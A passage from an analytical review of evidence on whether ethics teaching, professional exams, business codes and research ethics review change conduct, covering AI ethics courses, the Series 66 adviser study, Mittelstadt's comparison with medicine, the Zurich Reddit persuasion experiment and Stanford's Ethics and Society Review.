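The reviews differ on the best way to teach ethics, partly because they measured different outcomes. Noetel and Basarkod found that programmes built around student discussion worked well, while lectures and readings alone did not. But when other researchers sorted programmes by type, general discussion was among the weakest, with an average effect of d = 0.31. Programmes about following norms did little better, at 0.37.

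*Effective strategies for research integrity training*, a meta-analysis of 75 effect sizes from 30 studies, found that discussing and applying ethical standards helped people learn them, but courses that improved outcomes other than knowledge tended not to cover standards at all. The most effective courses got learners emotionally involved in working out how to deal with a problem, and courses based mainly on intellectual deliberation did significantly worse. Much of the disagreement between evaluations may arise because "discussion" can mean students arguing over what to do about a colleague's faked data or a seminar on Kant.

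The experiment with "sticky stories" supports the same conclusion, since vivid stories about developers' own systems led them to notice more kinds of harm. A company can probably teach staff its rule on storing location data with slides and a quiz, but they seem to need practice on realistic cases to notice when a manager's routine request breaks it.

Antes and colleagues also found that separate seminars worked better than ethics sessions inside existing courses, which weakens the case for the embedded model. A later study that compared the two directly did not confirm this. Both formats raised scores for perspective-taking, moral courage and confidence in handling moral problems, but neither improved moral judgement or knowledge of responsible research practices. The choice of format probably matters less than what students do in the sessions.

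### Courses for computing students

Research on AI ethics courses is recent. *Ethics in AI for Higher Education* (2026), a systematic review, covers 25 studies of AI ethics teaching published between 2021 and May 2025. Most concern whole courses taught fully or partly online. The better-known evaluations in computing concern ethics modules embedded in other courses and the teaching of general technology ethics.

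After Harvard piloted Embedded EthiCS, its organisers surveyed students across all the courses. According to Abdalla and colleagues, 85 per cent agreed that the ethics lecture had made them more interested in the moral issues it covered, and that they would like to learn more about ethics in future computer science courses. That is a good reason to keep running the programme, but it is evidence of satisfaction, which falls below the lowest of the six levels of outcome because students can enjoy a lecture without learning anything from it.

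Horton and colleagues at the University of Toronto developed a questionnaire on which students rate their interest in ethics and technology and their ability to deal with ethical problems. First-year students' ratings rose when their technical course included an ethics module. A second study compared one module with several, over more than one semester. The benefit of the first module appeared again, which is important because the field has few replications. Extra modules in the same semester did not make students more confident. Ratings fell between semesters, and a new module brought them back to the earlier level but no higher.

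The fall between semesters may mean that students lose the ability to deal with ethical problems within months, in which case training needs regular repetition. Alternatively, the questionnaire may partly measure how recently a student has attended an ethics lecture. A test with right and wrong answers, or a task in which students had to find the problem themselves, would help distinguish between these explanations.

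Padiyath, Fiesler and colleagues (2025), in *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index*, surveyed a wider group, recruiting students and professionals in the United States through an online survey platform. They asked participants how far they agreed with statements about technology, power and their own ability to act on ethical concerns. In the second of their two samples, which had 464 participants, they compared people who had and hadn't completed a computing ethics or professionalism course, controlling for student status, ethnicity, gender and age.

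People who had taken a course scored modestly higher on some parts of the index, with regression coefficients of .30 and .27. But they also believed more strongly in techno-solutionism, the idea that technology alone can solve society's problems, which is nearly the opposite of what most such courses try to teach.

Neither result shows what effect the courses had. People who care about ethics are more likely to choose an ethics course, and the four control variables don't measure how much someone cared beforehand. Selection could also explain the techno-solutionism if the courses are more common in programmes that attract enthusiasts for technology. The survey asked only whether people had taken a dedicated course, so it may have counted those who studied ethics in modules embedded in other courses as untrained. Padiyath and colleagues also asked people with industry experience whether they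 had ever noticed an ethical concern at work and acted on it. They compared the answers with scores on the index, but warned that acting on a concern might raise people's scores, rather than higher scores leading people to act.

### A comparison group at Princeton

A study of one Princeton University course is more informative because the researchers recruited a comparison group and registered their main predictions in advance. The course combined ethical theories and cases of social harm with role plays of software development, in which students made decisions with limited information. *Psychological Measurement of Technology Ethics Education using the REGAIN Empirical Framework* (Foster-Hanson, Oktar and colleagues, 2025) compared 67 of the course's 132 students with 315 students of similar majors and backgrounds who had not taken it. Google funded the work.

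Each student read four descriptions of products, such as face-recognition software, and imagined developing them. The first two descriptions did not mention any ethical concern. Students described how they would make decisions before they saw any question that used the word "ethics", so the questionnaire gave them fewer clues than most that it was about ethics.

| Average answer on a 7-point scale | Took the course | Comparison group |
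| --- | --- | --- |
| Sees the situation as a moral issue | 5.77 | 5.20 |
| Would rely on deliberation | 5.82 | 5.43 |
| Would seek more information first | 6.13 | 5.72 |
| Would seek out diverse perspectives | 5.92 | 5.51 |
| Would consider society's goals | 5.72 | 5.36 |
| Would consider the organisation's goals | 4.74 | 5.13 |

All of these differences were statistically significant. Students who had taken the course were also more likely to mention justice, bias or fairness when they listed, in their own words, what a developer should consider. They were no more confident than the others about making the decisions and thought the consequences were harder to predict, which seems a healthy result for a course on the harms of technology. They were also more pessimistic about the industry, believing that developers normally put more weight on their own careers.

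Foster-Hanson and colleagues could not show that the course made students better at anticipating harms nobody had pointed out. This is the skill a developer most needs, because product plans rarely include a description of the ethical problems.

The students chose the course, and about half of them chose to take part in the study. The researchers had planned to compare everyone's survey answers from the start and end of the semester, but only 33 students in the course group completed both surveys, so they dropped the comparison. In the early surveys, those 33 students hardly differed from the comparison group on general traits, except that they were less open-minded, which offers some reassurance that the two groups were similar at the start.

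### Workshops and role play

Practitioners get much shorter training than students, and surveys find that many of them think they get too little. Pant, Hoda and McIntosh (2024), in *Raising AI Ethics Awareness through an AI Ethics Quiz for Software Practitioners*, ran two one-hour workshops at an Australian IT company, one in person and one online. Participants heard a 20-minute talk on AI ethics, then filled in questionnaires about their awareness and knowledge before and after an online quiz. The 29 who joined the study rated their awareness and understanding significantly higher after the quiz.

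Participants had already heard the talk when they gave their "before" answers. The study therefore measured how they rated themselves before and after a quiz that told them how well they had done, and could not measure the effect of the whole workshop.

The quiz's scoring was also generous. It had 13 questions, each with four answers worth from one to four points. If the percentage score is the share of the maximum 52 points, someone who picks the worst answer every time gets 25 per cent, and someone who answers at random gets about 63 per cent on average. The feedback for a score of 63 per cent describes it as a "very good attempt" by a person on the way to becoming an AI ethics expert. Reading this may well lead people to rate their understanding higher, whatever they have learned.

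Pant and colleagues also asked whether participants felt more confident about handling ethical problems. Greater confidence isn't clearly warranted. *Testing an active intervention to deter researchers’ use of questionable research practices* cites evidence that research ethics training can make people overconfident about their ability to handle problems. The intervention it reports did not have the predicted effect and seemed to encourage participants to rationalise.

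Seo and colleagues tried a more active format with 45 science and engineering undergraduates at KAIST in South Korea. They adapted *Judgment Call*, a workshop game for industry teams, so that students played alongside several AI chatbots, each with a different ethical outlook, while another chatbot moderated. In a session of about 75 minutes, the group listed everyone a technology might affect. Each player then wrote reviews of it as one of those people, and the group used the reviews to identify the most serious problems and propose solutions.

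The game has students practise on a realistic case, as the more successful courses in the meta-analyses did. Seo and colleagues, who had no control group, measured very large gains of d = 1.43 and 1.28. On the usual reading of d, a gain of 1.43 moves the average student past about 92 per cent of the group's starting scores. It is also more than two and a half times the average in the randomised trials. Gains this large after about an hour are more likely to reflect the study's design than a real improvement of that size.

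### How before-and-after studies inflate gains

Suppose that 30 people rate their own awareness of AI ethics on a five-point scale, before and after a workshop. The first set of ratings has a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Nobody learns anything, but half the group go up by one point, out of politeness or because the phrase "AI ethics" now sounds familiar. The average rises by half a point, so the effect size is

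$$d = \frac{0.5}{0.8} \approx 0.63.$$

A workshop that taught nothing has now outperformed the average randomised trial.

The figure can grow again depending on how researchers calculate it. Some divide the average gain by the standard deviation of people's individual changes instead of the standard deviation of their scores. In this example, half the group changed by one point and half by zero. The standard deviation of the changes is therefore 0.5, and the effect size becomes 0.5 / 0.5 = 1.0. In general, if scores are equally spread before and after, and the two sets have a correlation of r, then

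$$d_{\text{changes}} = \frac{d}{\sqrt{2(1-r)}}.$$

If a study divides the average gain by the standard deviation of individual gains, a gain of half a standard deviation in scores becomes an effect size of 0.79 when the correlation between before and after scores is 0.8, and 1.12 when it is 0.9. People have improved by the same amount in both cases, so a reader who compares a before-and-after study with a controlled trial needs to know which formula each one used.

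Evaluators can account for score gains due to familiarity with the questions by having a control group answer them twice. This does not account for participants giving higher self-ratings out of politeness to the trainer, because the control group has no trainer. To address this, evaluators should give the control group a session on another topic, such as writing clear documentation, and have both groups identify the problem in a case instead of rating themselves.

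Before-and-after studies can also miss learning. A developer who has never thought about bias may rate their awareness at four out of five before the course, discover how much they had overlooked, and give themselves four again afterwards. To address this, the evaluation in *Fostering Critical Thinking, Reasoning, and Argumentation Skills through Bioethics Education* had students rate both their present and earlier selves at the end of the programme. This lets students apply the same standard to both ratings, but it also makes it easy for them to report the improvement that the teacher hopes for.

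Foster-Hanson and colleagues cite research suggesting that engineering students can become less concerned about ethics during their education. A course that only stopped this decline would appear useless in a before-and-after comparison. For a one-hour workshop, however, such a comparison is more likely to overstate the effect than understate it, because participants have little time to change for other reasons and can easily guess what the organisers want to hear.

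### From questionnaires to conduct

A job search is often the first time computer science students have to weigh their ethical views against something they badly want. Abdalla and colleagues surveyed 129 students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States, all from institutions that taught AI ethics in some form. Respondents listed the companies they had applied to, ranked what they looked for in a job, and said how concerned they would be if their work served military purposes, harmed the environment, invaded people's privacy, damaged mental health or supported a company that exploited workers.

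Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, both have military contracts. If someone had applied to either company but objected strongly to military work, the survey software displayed a message pointing out the conflict between their answers and asking for their thoughts.

Most respondents ranked pay, location and workplace culture above ethical and social issues. Those who had applied to companies whose activities troubled them often said that they needed the money (one would "take an internship from Satan if it means I don't go homeless") or that no employer was any better.

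The survey can't show whether the ethics teaching failed, because it had no comparison group of students without any ethics teaching, who might have cared even less. Someone who ranks pay first may also still turn down the worst employers. The sample was small and made up of volunteers. Since people who answer unpaid surveys tend to be more socially engaged than average, students in general may give ethics even less weight than these did. The survey does show that students can hold an ethical view, state it clearly on a questionnaire, and still apply to a company that conflicts with it. Higher questionnaire scores in the other studies are therefore weak evidence about conduct.

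Ethics teaching can change conduct in at least one setting. *Teaching epistemic integrity to promote reliable scientific communication* cites a randomised trial by Schwitzgebel and colleagues, and a direct replication, in which university classes on animal ethics led students to eat less meat at a local restaurant. This decision is unusually easy to influence, though, because students choose their own lunch, give up little by eating vegetarian, and don't affect anyone's deadline, whereas a developer who wants to remove a feature has to persuade a manager.

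The table places the main studies on the six levels.

| Study | Comparison | What the researchers measured | Level of outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harvard survey | None | Interest in ethics | None |
| Toronto studies | Same students over time; one module or several | Self-rated interest and ability | None directly |
| Pant and colleagues | Same people before and after a quiz | Self-rated awareness and understanding | Knowledge |
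| Padiyath and colleagues | People who had not taken a course | Self-reported attitudes | Judgement |
| Seo and colleagues | Same students before and after | Ethical sensitivity | Judgement |
| Foster-Hanson and colleagues | Students who had not taken the course | Moral awareness and stated plans | Judgement and intention |
| Noetel and Basarkod | Mostly randomly assigned control groups | Sensitivity, reasoning and motivation | Judgement and intention |
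| Abdalla and colleagues | None | Job applications, as students reported them | Conduct |
| Animal ethics trials | Randomly assigned control groups | Meat-eating at a restaurant | Conduct |

The meta-analyses of science and business courses pooled results from several levels, mostly the lower ones. None of the studies in the table measured products or harm. The experiment on biased algorithms did examine products, but the engineers got brief written advice, not a course.

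Evidence from inside companies is even more limited. The AI Ethics Quiz study ended with a questionnaire given in the same hour as the training. The follow-up to the sticky-stories experiment relied on a few participants' own accounts.

An AI company could run a much better test at little cost. It could choose at random which teams take the training this quarter and which take it next quarter. Before the second group is trained, it could compare the risks each group entered in impact assessments, the features they changed or dropped, and the launches they delayed. Someone who did not know which teams had been trained would need to judge whether the risks were real, since newly trained teams might list more risks without finding more real ones. Researchers in finance have tracked conduct in a similar way, by comparing the misconduct records of investment advisers who took different versions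 of a licensing exam.

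## Evidence from professions with licences, exams and enforced codes

To learn whether training changes conduct, a researcher needs to know what people studied and how the same people behaved afterwards. Both are difficult to observe, according to Zachary Kowaleski, an accounting professor at Notre Dame quoted in *Yes, ethics can be taught* (Beasley, 2019). American financial advisers are an exception because their industry's self-regulator runs a public database, BrokerCheck, which lists the exams each adviser has passed, the firms they have worked for, and their customer disputes and disciplinary actions.

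Nobody keeps such a register of AI developers, who need no licence. An employer may know which staff took an ethics course and which of them later hid a bad test result, but it has little reason to publish this information. California now requires incident reports, but companies file them about their models, not about individual employees. The best evidence on conduct therefore comes from other occupations, and its value depends on how closely they resemble AI development.

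### The investment adviser exam

Many securities representatives in the United States qualify to give investment advice by passing an exam called the Series 66. Its rules and ethics questions cover record-keeping, disclosure, how advisers may charge, and their fiduciary duty to put the client's interests before their own. Until the end of 2009, these questions made up 80 per cent of the exam, and technical material made up the rest. On 1 January 2010 the split became 50–50 in response to calls for more technical training, according to Sutherland (2020), in *Study finds ethics can be taught—in finance, at least*. The technical topics in NASAA's *Uniform Combined State Law Examination (Series 66) Exam Specifications and Outline* (2011) include financial ratios, net present value and types of investment risk.

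One study guide recommends 75 to 100 hours of preparation. If candidates divided that time in proportion to the number of questions on each topic, those who took the older exam spent about 23 to 30 hours more on rules and ethics.

The change allowed a natural experiment, in which researchers compare people who were and were not affected by a change made for other reasons. *Can ethics be taught?* (Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter, 2020) used data on nearly 1.2 million advisers and representatives who worked at US broker-dealers between 2007 and 2017. It compared advisers with the same employer, in the same location and year, who had passed different versions of the exam, accounting for differences in experience and qualifications. Comparing colleagues is important because misconduct rates vary widely between firms. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016)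 found that more than one adviser in seven had a misconduct record at some large firms, compared with about one in 36 at another.

Advisers who had passed the older exam were one-fourth less likely to commit misconduct in any given year. That is a large relative effect on a rare event. Egan and colleagues found that 0.60 per cent of American advisers acquired a new misconduct record in a year, and that 7.28 per cent had at least one from some point in their careers. If 0.60 per cent was the yearly rate among people who took the newer exam, the rate for the older exam would be

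$$0.60\% \times (1 - 0.25) = 0.45\%.$$

The difference is 0.15 percentage points, or 15 fewer offenders a year among every 10,000 advisers. Over ten years, if each year's risk were independent, about 5.8 per cent of the newer group and 4.4 per cent of the older group would acquire a record, a difference of one adviser in 70. These figures are only illustrative, because Egan and colleagues studied all advisers from 2005 to 2015, not the exam study's sample. Each offence can be serious, though. The median client settlement was $40,000 and the mean about $550,000.

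The records include only misconduct that somebody noticed. About half of those in Egan and colleagues' data came from disputes that ended in the customer's favour, so an adviser whose clients never discover the misconduct can have a clean record. An exam that taught advisers to hide their misconduct would also reduce the number of records, although advisers seem unlikely to learn that from questions on disclosure and record-keeping.

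The study also could not separate the benefit of more ethics from the drawback of less finance, since one replaced the other. Sutherland notes that advisers who took the newer exam may give better recommendations, but the study did not assess this.

### Learning or selection

Kowaleski and colleagues believed that the older exam changed what advisers considered acceptable. They concluded that neither better knowledge of specific rules nor selection fully explained the result. The exam might have affected who became an adviser, since people who disliked studying rules might have stayed away or failed.

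Their evidence against the knowledge explanation is that the older exam was also associated with fewer thefts, forgeries and frauds. Advisers know without an exam that forging a client's signature is wrong. If the exam had worked only by teaching obscure rules, it should have made no difference to these offences.

Differences in how advisers responded help show whether the exam changed behaviour or only filtered people out. According to MIT Sloan's press release *Can ethics be taught?* (2019), the exam mattered most for the least experienced advisers and for those with no previous misconduct. Candidates had worked in the industry for five years on average before passing, so many already had a track record. For advisers with past misconduct, the version of the exam made little or no difference. This fits the researchers' idea of "priming", in which early exposure to ethics prepares people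 for later temptations. It fits less well with the idea that the older exam filtered out unscrupulous people, because a filter should also have left better-behaved advisers among those with past misconduct.

About half of advisers lose their jobs after misconduct, and many of those do not return to the industry within a year. Advisers who qualified before 2010 had more time to offend and leave, so those still working in, say, 2015 might be unusually honest whatever exam they took. Matching advisers on experience reduces this bias but may not remove it.

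The difficulty of the exam may also have changed. RIA Compliance Consultants' *Recent Changes Regarding the Series 65 and Series 66 Examinations* (2010) records that the pass mark of a related exam, the Series 65, rose from 68.5 to 72 per cent on the same day. If the Series 66 also became harder, the two groups might differ in ability as well as in what they studied. The comparison is still much stronger evidence about conduct than any before-and-after questionnaire, because the advisers were at work, with money at stake, and did not know that anyone would compare them.

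The older exam also predicted how advisers reacted to other people's misconduct. Many advisers left Wells Fargo after the public learned in 2016 that the bank had opened millions of fake accounts to meet sales targets, and those who had passed the older exam were the most likely to leave. Across the industry, advisers who had passed it were 6.5 per cent more likely to leave firms before major scandals, according to Walsh's *Can ethics be taught?*. They may have noticed aggressive sales practices or seen managers ignore offenders.

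Advisers who leave a firm avoid taking part in its misconduct, but they don't protect its clients by leaving. Kowaleski and colleagues suggest that these departures can create a vicious cycle, in which a bad culture drives away the people most likely to resist it.

### What studies of business codes have found

Most occupations have no comparable exam or register, but many companies have a code of conduct. *The Effectiveness of Business Codes* (Kaptein and Schwartz, 2008) reviews 79 empirical studies of whether such codes work.

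| Result | Studies | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Codes are effective | 28 | 35% |
| Weak positive relationship | 13 | 16% |
| No significant relationship | 26 | 33% |
| Mixed results | 11 | 14% |
| Negative relationship | 1 | 1% |

The tally is imprecise. A 1987 study by Mathews appears under three of these headings, and one by Peppas appears under two. Kaptein and Schwartz also list a survey by Rich and colleagues as positive, although they report elsewhere in the review that its respondents, corporate controllers and accountants, saw no improvement in behaviour from a code.

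More seriously, the researchers had measured different things. Some defined a code as a list of rules and others as a statement of values, and "effective" could mean anything from less fraud to a better reputation. In 61 per cent of the studies, researchers asked people for their perceptions, and these questionnaires tended to give the most favourable results. In one, 91 per cent of managers were satisfied with their company's code, but that does not prove that anyone followed it. Studies of students were more negative, perhaps because many tested students' decisions immediately after they had read a code once, as the ACM experiment later did.

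Only four studies used more or less objective data on practice. Mathews compared 485 American manufacturers and found that those with codes faced slightly fewer civil actions from federal regulators, but the difference was not significant. Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret, since a company may adopt a code because it is already in legal trouble. Kaptein and Wempe found that damage to company vehicles at Schiphol Airport in the Netherlands fell by 25 per cent in the six months after the airport introduced a code, but a before-and-after change at one airport could have many causes.

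In an experiment by Ford and colleagues (1982), participants imagined that their boss had made a major error in a report and wanted them to sign it and destroy the correct figures. Some learned that the company's code promised amnesty to an employee who told the boss's superior the truth. Others learned that the code did not cover the situation. The two groups' decisions differed by only 3 per cent. Ford and colleagues concluded that codes are not really effective, but Kaptein and Schwartz reply that the experiment showed only that the manager's influence is greater than the code's. Either reading suggests that a code would do little to sway a developer whose manager wants to hide a failed test.

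Later research focuses more on what companies do with a code. *Toward Effective Codes* (Kaptein, 2011) found that having a code explained very little of the unethical behaviour that people observed. A model that added the code's content, how often and how well the company communicated it, and whether senior and local managers supported it explained 32 per cent. Some codes backfired. Similarly, in the one negative study in the 2008 review, a code without other support worsened employees' perceptions of ethical behaviour at work, while a code with training and an ethics office improved them.

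Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, describes a meta-analysis that also found an effect only where companies embedded codes in their culture and actively enforced them. But his summary of the wider literature is somewhat too pessimistic. He cites a 1996 study by McCabe, Treviño and Butterfield among those that, like the ACM experiment, found little effect, while Kaptein and Schwartz count its result as positive.

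The conclusion about enforcement is plausible but rests mostly on correlations. Companies that enforce their codes probably also hire more carefully and have better managers. *The Ethics of Codes of Ethics*, an Australian National University thesis, warns that many of the primary studies are poor and that there are few meta-analyses.

### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

By 2019, at least 84 initiatives had published AI principles, and many had settled on ones close to those of medical ethics, such as preventing harm and respecting people's autonomy. Mittelstadt, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, argued that medicine could put such principles into practice because it has four things that AI development lacks.

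Doctors share a basic aim, the patient's health, and owe the patient a fiduciary duty. A private company's developers work for its shareholders, and the people their system affects may not be the company's customers. Medicine also has a long professional history in which scandals led to specific rules. For example, abuses in the Tuskegee syphilis study and other American research led to the National Research Act of 1974. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no comparable shared account of what a good developer does.

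Medicine also has ethics committees, professional boards and hospital policies that turn broad principles into decisions about particular cases. A developer told that a system should be "fair" must choose between incompatible definitions of fairness, usually without such help. A negligent doctor can also lose a licence or face a malpractice claim, while AI development has few comparable penalties.

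Mittelstadt accepts that hospitals and drug companies also have to make money, but argues that strict regulation protects patients from the worst effects of commercial pressure. Laws passed since he wrote have narrowed the regulatory gap between AI companies and medicine, but they have done less to hold individual developers accountable.

*The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* (2021) proposes medicine as the model for a professional code in AI because both fields greatly affect society. That is a good reason to want a strong code but doesn't show that one would work. The paper's history of medicine supports its case better, since the British and American medical associations drafted their first codes only in the nineteenth century and the profession has revised its standards ever since. Medicine, too, once lacked most of what Mittelstadt lists, so AI's lack of a professional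 history may be a reason to start building institutions. Mittelstadt agrees that stronger standards are possible but expects them to be harder to write for large, mixed teams whose systems nobody fully understands.

Financial advisers are a better counterexample to Mittelstadt's argument. Their interests often conflict with their clients', since they can earn more by selling an unsuitable product, and the public ranks them among the least trustworthy professionals. Yet advisers whose exam covered more ethics committed less misconduct, so ethics training doesn't seem to need a shared aim like the patient's health to work. This doesn't refute Mittelstadt's point about accountability, because advisers do have regulators, public records and licences. A fiduciary duty isn't enough by itself. Egan and colleagues found the same patterns of misconduct among advisers who had that duty as among advisers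 in general.

Mittelstadt also doesn't measure how much of doctors' good conduct comes from their codes and boards, and this is hard to tell from misconduct figures. Egan and colleagues put the annual rate of medical malpractice at roughly 1 per cent, similar to the rate of adviser misconduct. But malpractice affects more than half of American physicians at some point, which suggests much of it is bad luck, while adviser misconduct is concentrated among repeat offenders.

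He proposes going beyond principles by licensing developers, starting with those who build high-risk systems such as face recognition for the police, and by holding organisations responsible as well as individuals. The studies of business codes support organisational responsibility more directly than licensing, which none of them tested.

### Whether the adviser result would carry over to AI developers

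An exam for AI developers with as much ethics in it as the older Series 66 could reduce misconduct by something like a quarter only if it required serious study and failing had consequences. Advisers studied for many hours because they had to pass before they could give advice. A one-hour workshop with a lenient quiz is a different kind of training, so the adviser result provides almost no evidence about its effects. A company could get closer to the advisers' situation by allowing only staff who had passed a demanding exam to approve a model's release.

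Developers would also need to recognise misconduct when they saw it. Some of their duties, such as not falsifying safety tests or taking users' private messages without permission, are as clear as an adviser's duty not to forge signatures. The adviser study's result is most likely to carry over to breaches of duties like these. It is harder to judge whether a team has tested a model thoroughly enough, and careful people disagree about it. The study doesn't show that an exam improves that kind of judgement.

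An adviser can usually avoid misconduct by declining to do something. In AI development, large teams share responsibility, and Mittelstadt notes that people can rarely trace a problem to one person or action. One developer's better conduct may therefore not change the product. Training would be more likely to change products if it reached the managers who set deadlines and decide on releases.

Misconduct is also harder to detect in AI development than in financial advice. A client who loses savings has a strong reason to complain, while someone rejected for a job by a biased model may never learn that a model was involved. Sutherland suggests that ethics training works partly by making advisers value their reputation more and by making misconduct feel worse. The first mechanism depends on a real chance of exposure, which most developers don't face. The second could work without it, but Mittelstadt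 cites research showing that professionals behave less ethically when they are further from potential victims.

The findings on experience and workplace culture probably do apply to AI developers, since habits and bad examples are not unique to finance. They support teaching ethics to students and new employees. Training is likely to help less at companies where cutting corners is already normal, because the exam made little or no difference to advisers at firms where misconduct was common. Developers who did learn something might resign from such a company, as the advisers did.

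Even cutting misconduct by a quarter would not do the same amount of good in AI development as in finance. Financial harm comes from many separate offences, so preventing one in four prevents a good deal of it. At an AI company, a few people can make a decision that affects hundreds of millions of users, and if they choose wrongly, better conduct among their colleagues may do little to reduce the damage.

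## Records of ethics review in AI research

Ethics reviewers examine a project's decisions rather than training the people who make them, so they can stop or change a harmful project even if nobody on the team has learned anything. Reviews also leave written records, which researchers can sometimes use to compare a project before and after review and see whether anyone changed what they did. They could not learn this from a questionnaire.

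Ethics review in AI research takes three main forms. They differ in how early reviewers see a project and in what they can withhold from the people running it.

| Design | When reviewers see the project | Risks they consider | What they can withhold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Institutional review board (IRB) | Before researchers collect data | Harm to the people studied | Permission to begin |
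| Stanford's Ethics and Society Review | After a funder selects the project, before it pays | Harm to society, to groups within it and to the wider world | Grant money |
| Conference ethics review | After the research is finished | Both kinds, depending on the conference | Publication at that conference |

### What institutional review boards miss

IRBs don't consider a study's long-range effects on society, and they decline to review much AI research because it studies algorithms rather than people. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, report that most AI research at Stanford, their own university, proceeds without IRB review for this reason.

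The record is mixed even for the risks that IRBs do consider. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) describes a large literature in which researchers generally accept that the boards are necessary but complain of bureaucracy and inconsistent decisions. But review can change a study. *More Than 63% of IEEE VIS Research Liable to be Retracted?!* (2026) describes a data visualisation study in which ethics review forced the team to show participants graphic content in person instead of online.

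In *Navigating the Ethics of Internet Measurement* (2025), researchers who study how the internet works described ethics boards that lacked the expertise to judge their work. One board had looked only for the problems typical of psychology experiments and overlooked the danger to people living under repressive governments. One interviewee said they had "never seen one of those boards actually take a strong stance on ethics".

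### The University of Zurich experiment

A 2025 scandal shows that an ethics review can achieve little even when the reviewers identify the right problems. In April 2024, the ethics committee of the University of Zurich's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences considered four studies proposed by one researcher, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. One would use AI bots on Reddit to test how well a language model could change people's minds.

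The committee called this study "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules, a university spokesperson said in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The spokesperson added that the committee's assessments are "not legally binding".

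The experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025 on r/changemyview, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The forum prohibited AI-generated comments, but the bots posted more than 1,700, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. One bot posed as a survivor of statutory rape, and another as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, a second model guessed the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their old posts so that the bot could tailor its argument. The researchers falsely told this model that the users had given informed consent.

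Neither the users nor the forum's moderators knew about the experiment until it was over. The researchers had therefore ignored at least two of the committee's three recommendations. They later argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the topic was important enough to justify breaking the rules.

In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, set out what a committee should check before it allows research without consent. The risk should be no greater than in daily life, no other method should be able to answer the question, and the knowledge should be valuable enough to justify waiving consent. Researchers must then tell participants as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. Hurst would also have required permission from the Reddit moderators, just as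 researchers need a head teacher's permission to run a study in a school.

The Reddit study probably failed the first test, because people don't normally share traumatic experiences with strangers in their daily lives. But Hurst conceded that a committee might not have foreseen that a bot would pose as a trauma therapist. A general ban on invented identities would have covered this even if no one had predicted it. The researchers could also have caught the problem later, since they read every comment before it went online to check that it was harmless, but they let the false identities through.

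The plan may also have changed after the review. Notebookcheck reported that the moderators accused the researchers of getting approval for arguments based on people's values and then switching to personalised arguments. The lead researcher had left the university in September 2024, two months before the experiment began, and the university argued that the researchers were responsible. Zurich's data protection commissioner did not know whether to investigate the university or the individuals.

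Afterwards, the committee told the moderators that it had given the principal investigator a formal warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The moderators also wanted the university to block publication. The university replied that this was outside its purview and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate because the risks were minimal. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen. The researchers decided not to publish only after a public outcry, and the university announced their decision while Reddit was preparing legal demands.

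The University of Zurich ethics committee promised stricter reviews and said it would coordinate with online communities before future experiments. Its September 2025 guide for applicants, *Wegeleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät*, does not mention online communities or platform rules. It requires researchers to explain any deception to participants immediately after collecting the data, and to get written consent for data they gathered covertly. Researchers may register a group of studies for up to four years and decide for themselves whether a later change of plan needs a new application.

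This experiment was clearly the kind of study ethics boards usually review, because it manipulated real people. By contrast, OpenAI has tested how persuasive its models are using a downloaded copy of discussions from the same forum. An IRB would find little to object to in such a test, even if the results helped someone build a more manipulative chatbot.

### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

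Stanford set up its Ethics and Society Review in 2020 to cover the harms to society that institutional review boards leave out. The review first applied to grants from the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI, which agreed to withhold money until researchers had completed it.

Applicants submit a short two-part statement with their proposal. In the first part, they describe the risks to society as a whole, to particular groups and to other countries. In the second, they propose principles that everyone in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and explain how their own design applies them. The organisers added the second part because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

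HAI first selects proposals for funding on their scientific merit. Each proposal is then read by at least two members of a panel whose disciplines range from computer science to philosophy and medicine. They score their concern from 1 to 5 and write comments, and the panel meets to discuss the most worrying projects. Some applicants pass straight away. Others must reply to the comments, sometimes more than once, until the panel is satisfied with their plans. The panel can recommend against funding as a last resort, but HAI makes the final decision.

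In the first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small "seed" grants. It asked the applicants for all six large grants and ten of the seed grants (29 per cent) to respond to its concerns, and it eventually supported all 41 proposals.

One large project planned to build AI tutors. The panel pointed out that software rewarded for keeping students engaged might concentrate on those likely to stay anyway and neglect those at risk of dropping out. The researchers committed to testing the system with diverse groups of students and designing it to be used with a teacher in the room.

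The panel got a weaker commitment from a team that wanted to build technology to detect stress at work, which an oppressive employer could use for surveillance. It asked for specific design features to address this risk. The researchers explained how they would protect their data, but not what early steps they would take against misuse of a commercial version. They eventually promised to explain their design's privacy features in every paper. The panel accepted this, although such a promise is much easier to keep than one to make surveillance difficult.

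### Whether the Stanford review changed projects

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the researchers behind the seed grants and got answers from 23 of the 35 projects. All respondents were willing to go through the review again, and 15 of the 26 (58 per cent) said it had influenced the design of their project. Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 37 to 77 per cent for this share.

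The interviews suggest that "influenced" often meant a modest effect. Four of the 16 researchers interviewed could name a specific part of their project that they had changed. Two of these described significant changes, and one had considered rebuilding the whole project around privacy. Six more were at an early stage and expected the review to affect their work later. Five reported no change. The remaining researcher said that the panel's comments might have made a difference, but they concerned data the team had already collected.

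All of this evidence is self-reported. Nobody compared the finished research with the original proposals, and the survey had no comparison group. A few researchers had applied for the grant because it included an ethics review, so they were probably more receptive than most. But the survey left out the six large grants, where the panel had asked every team to respond and may have had more influence.

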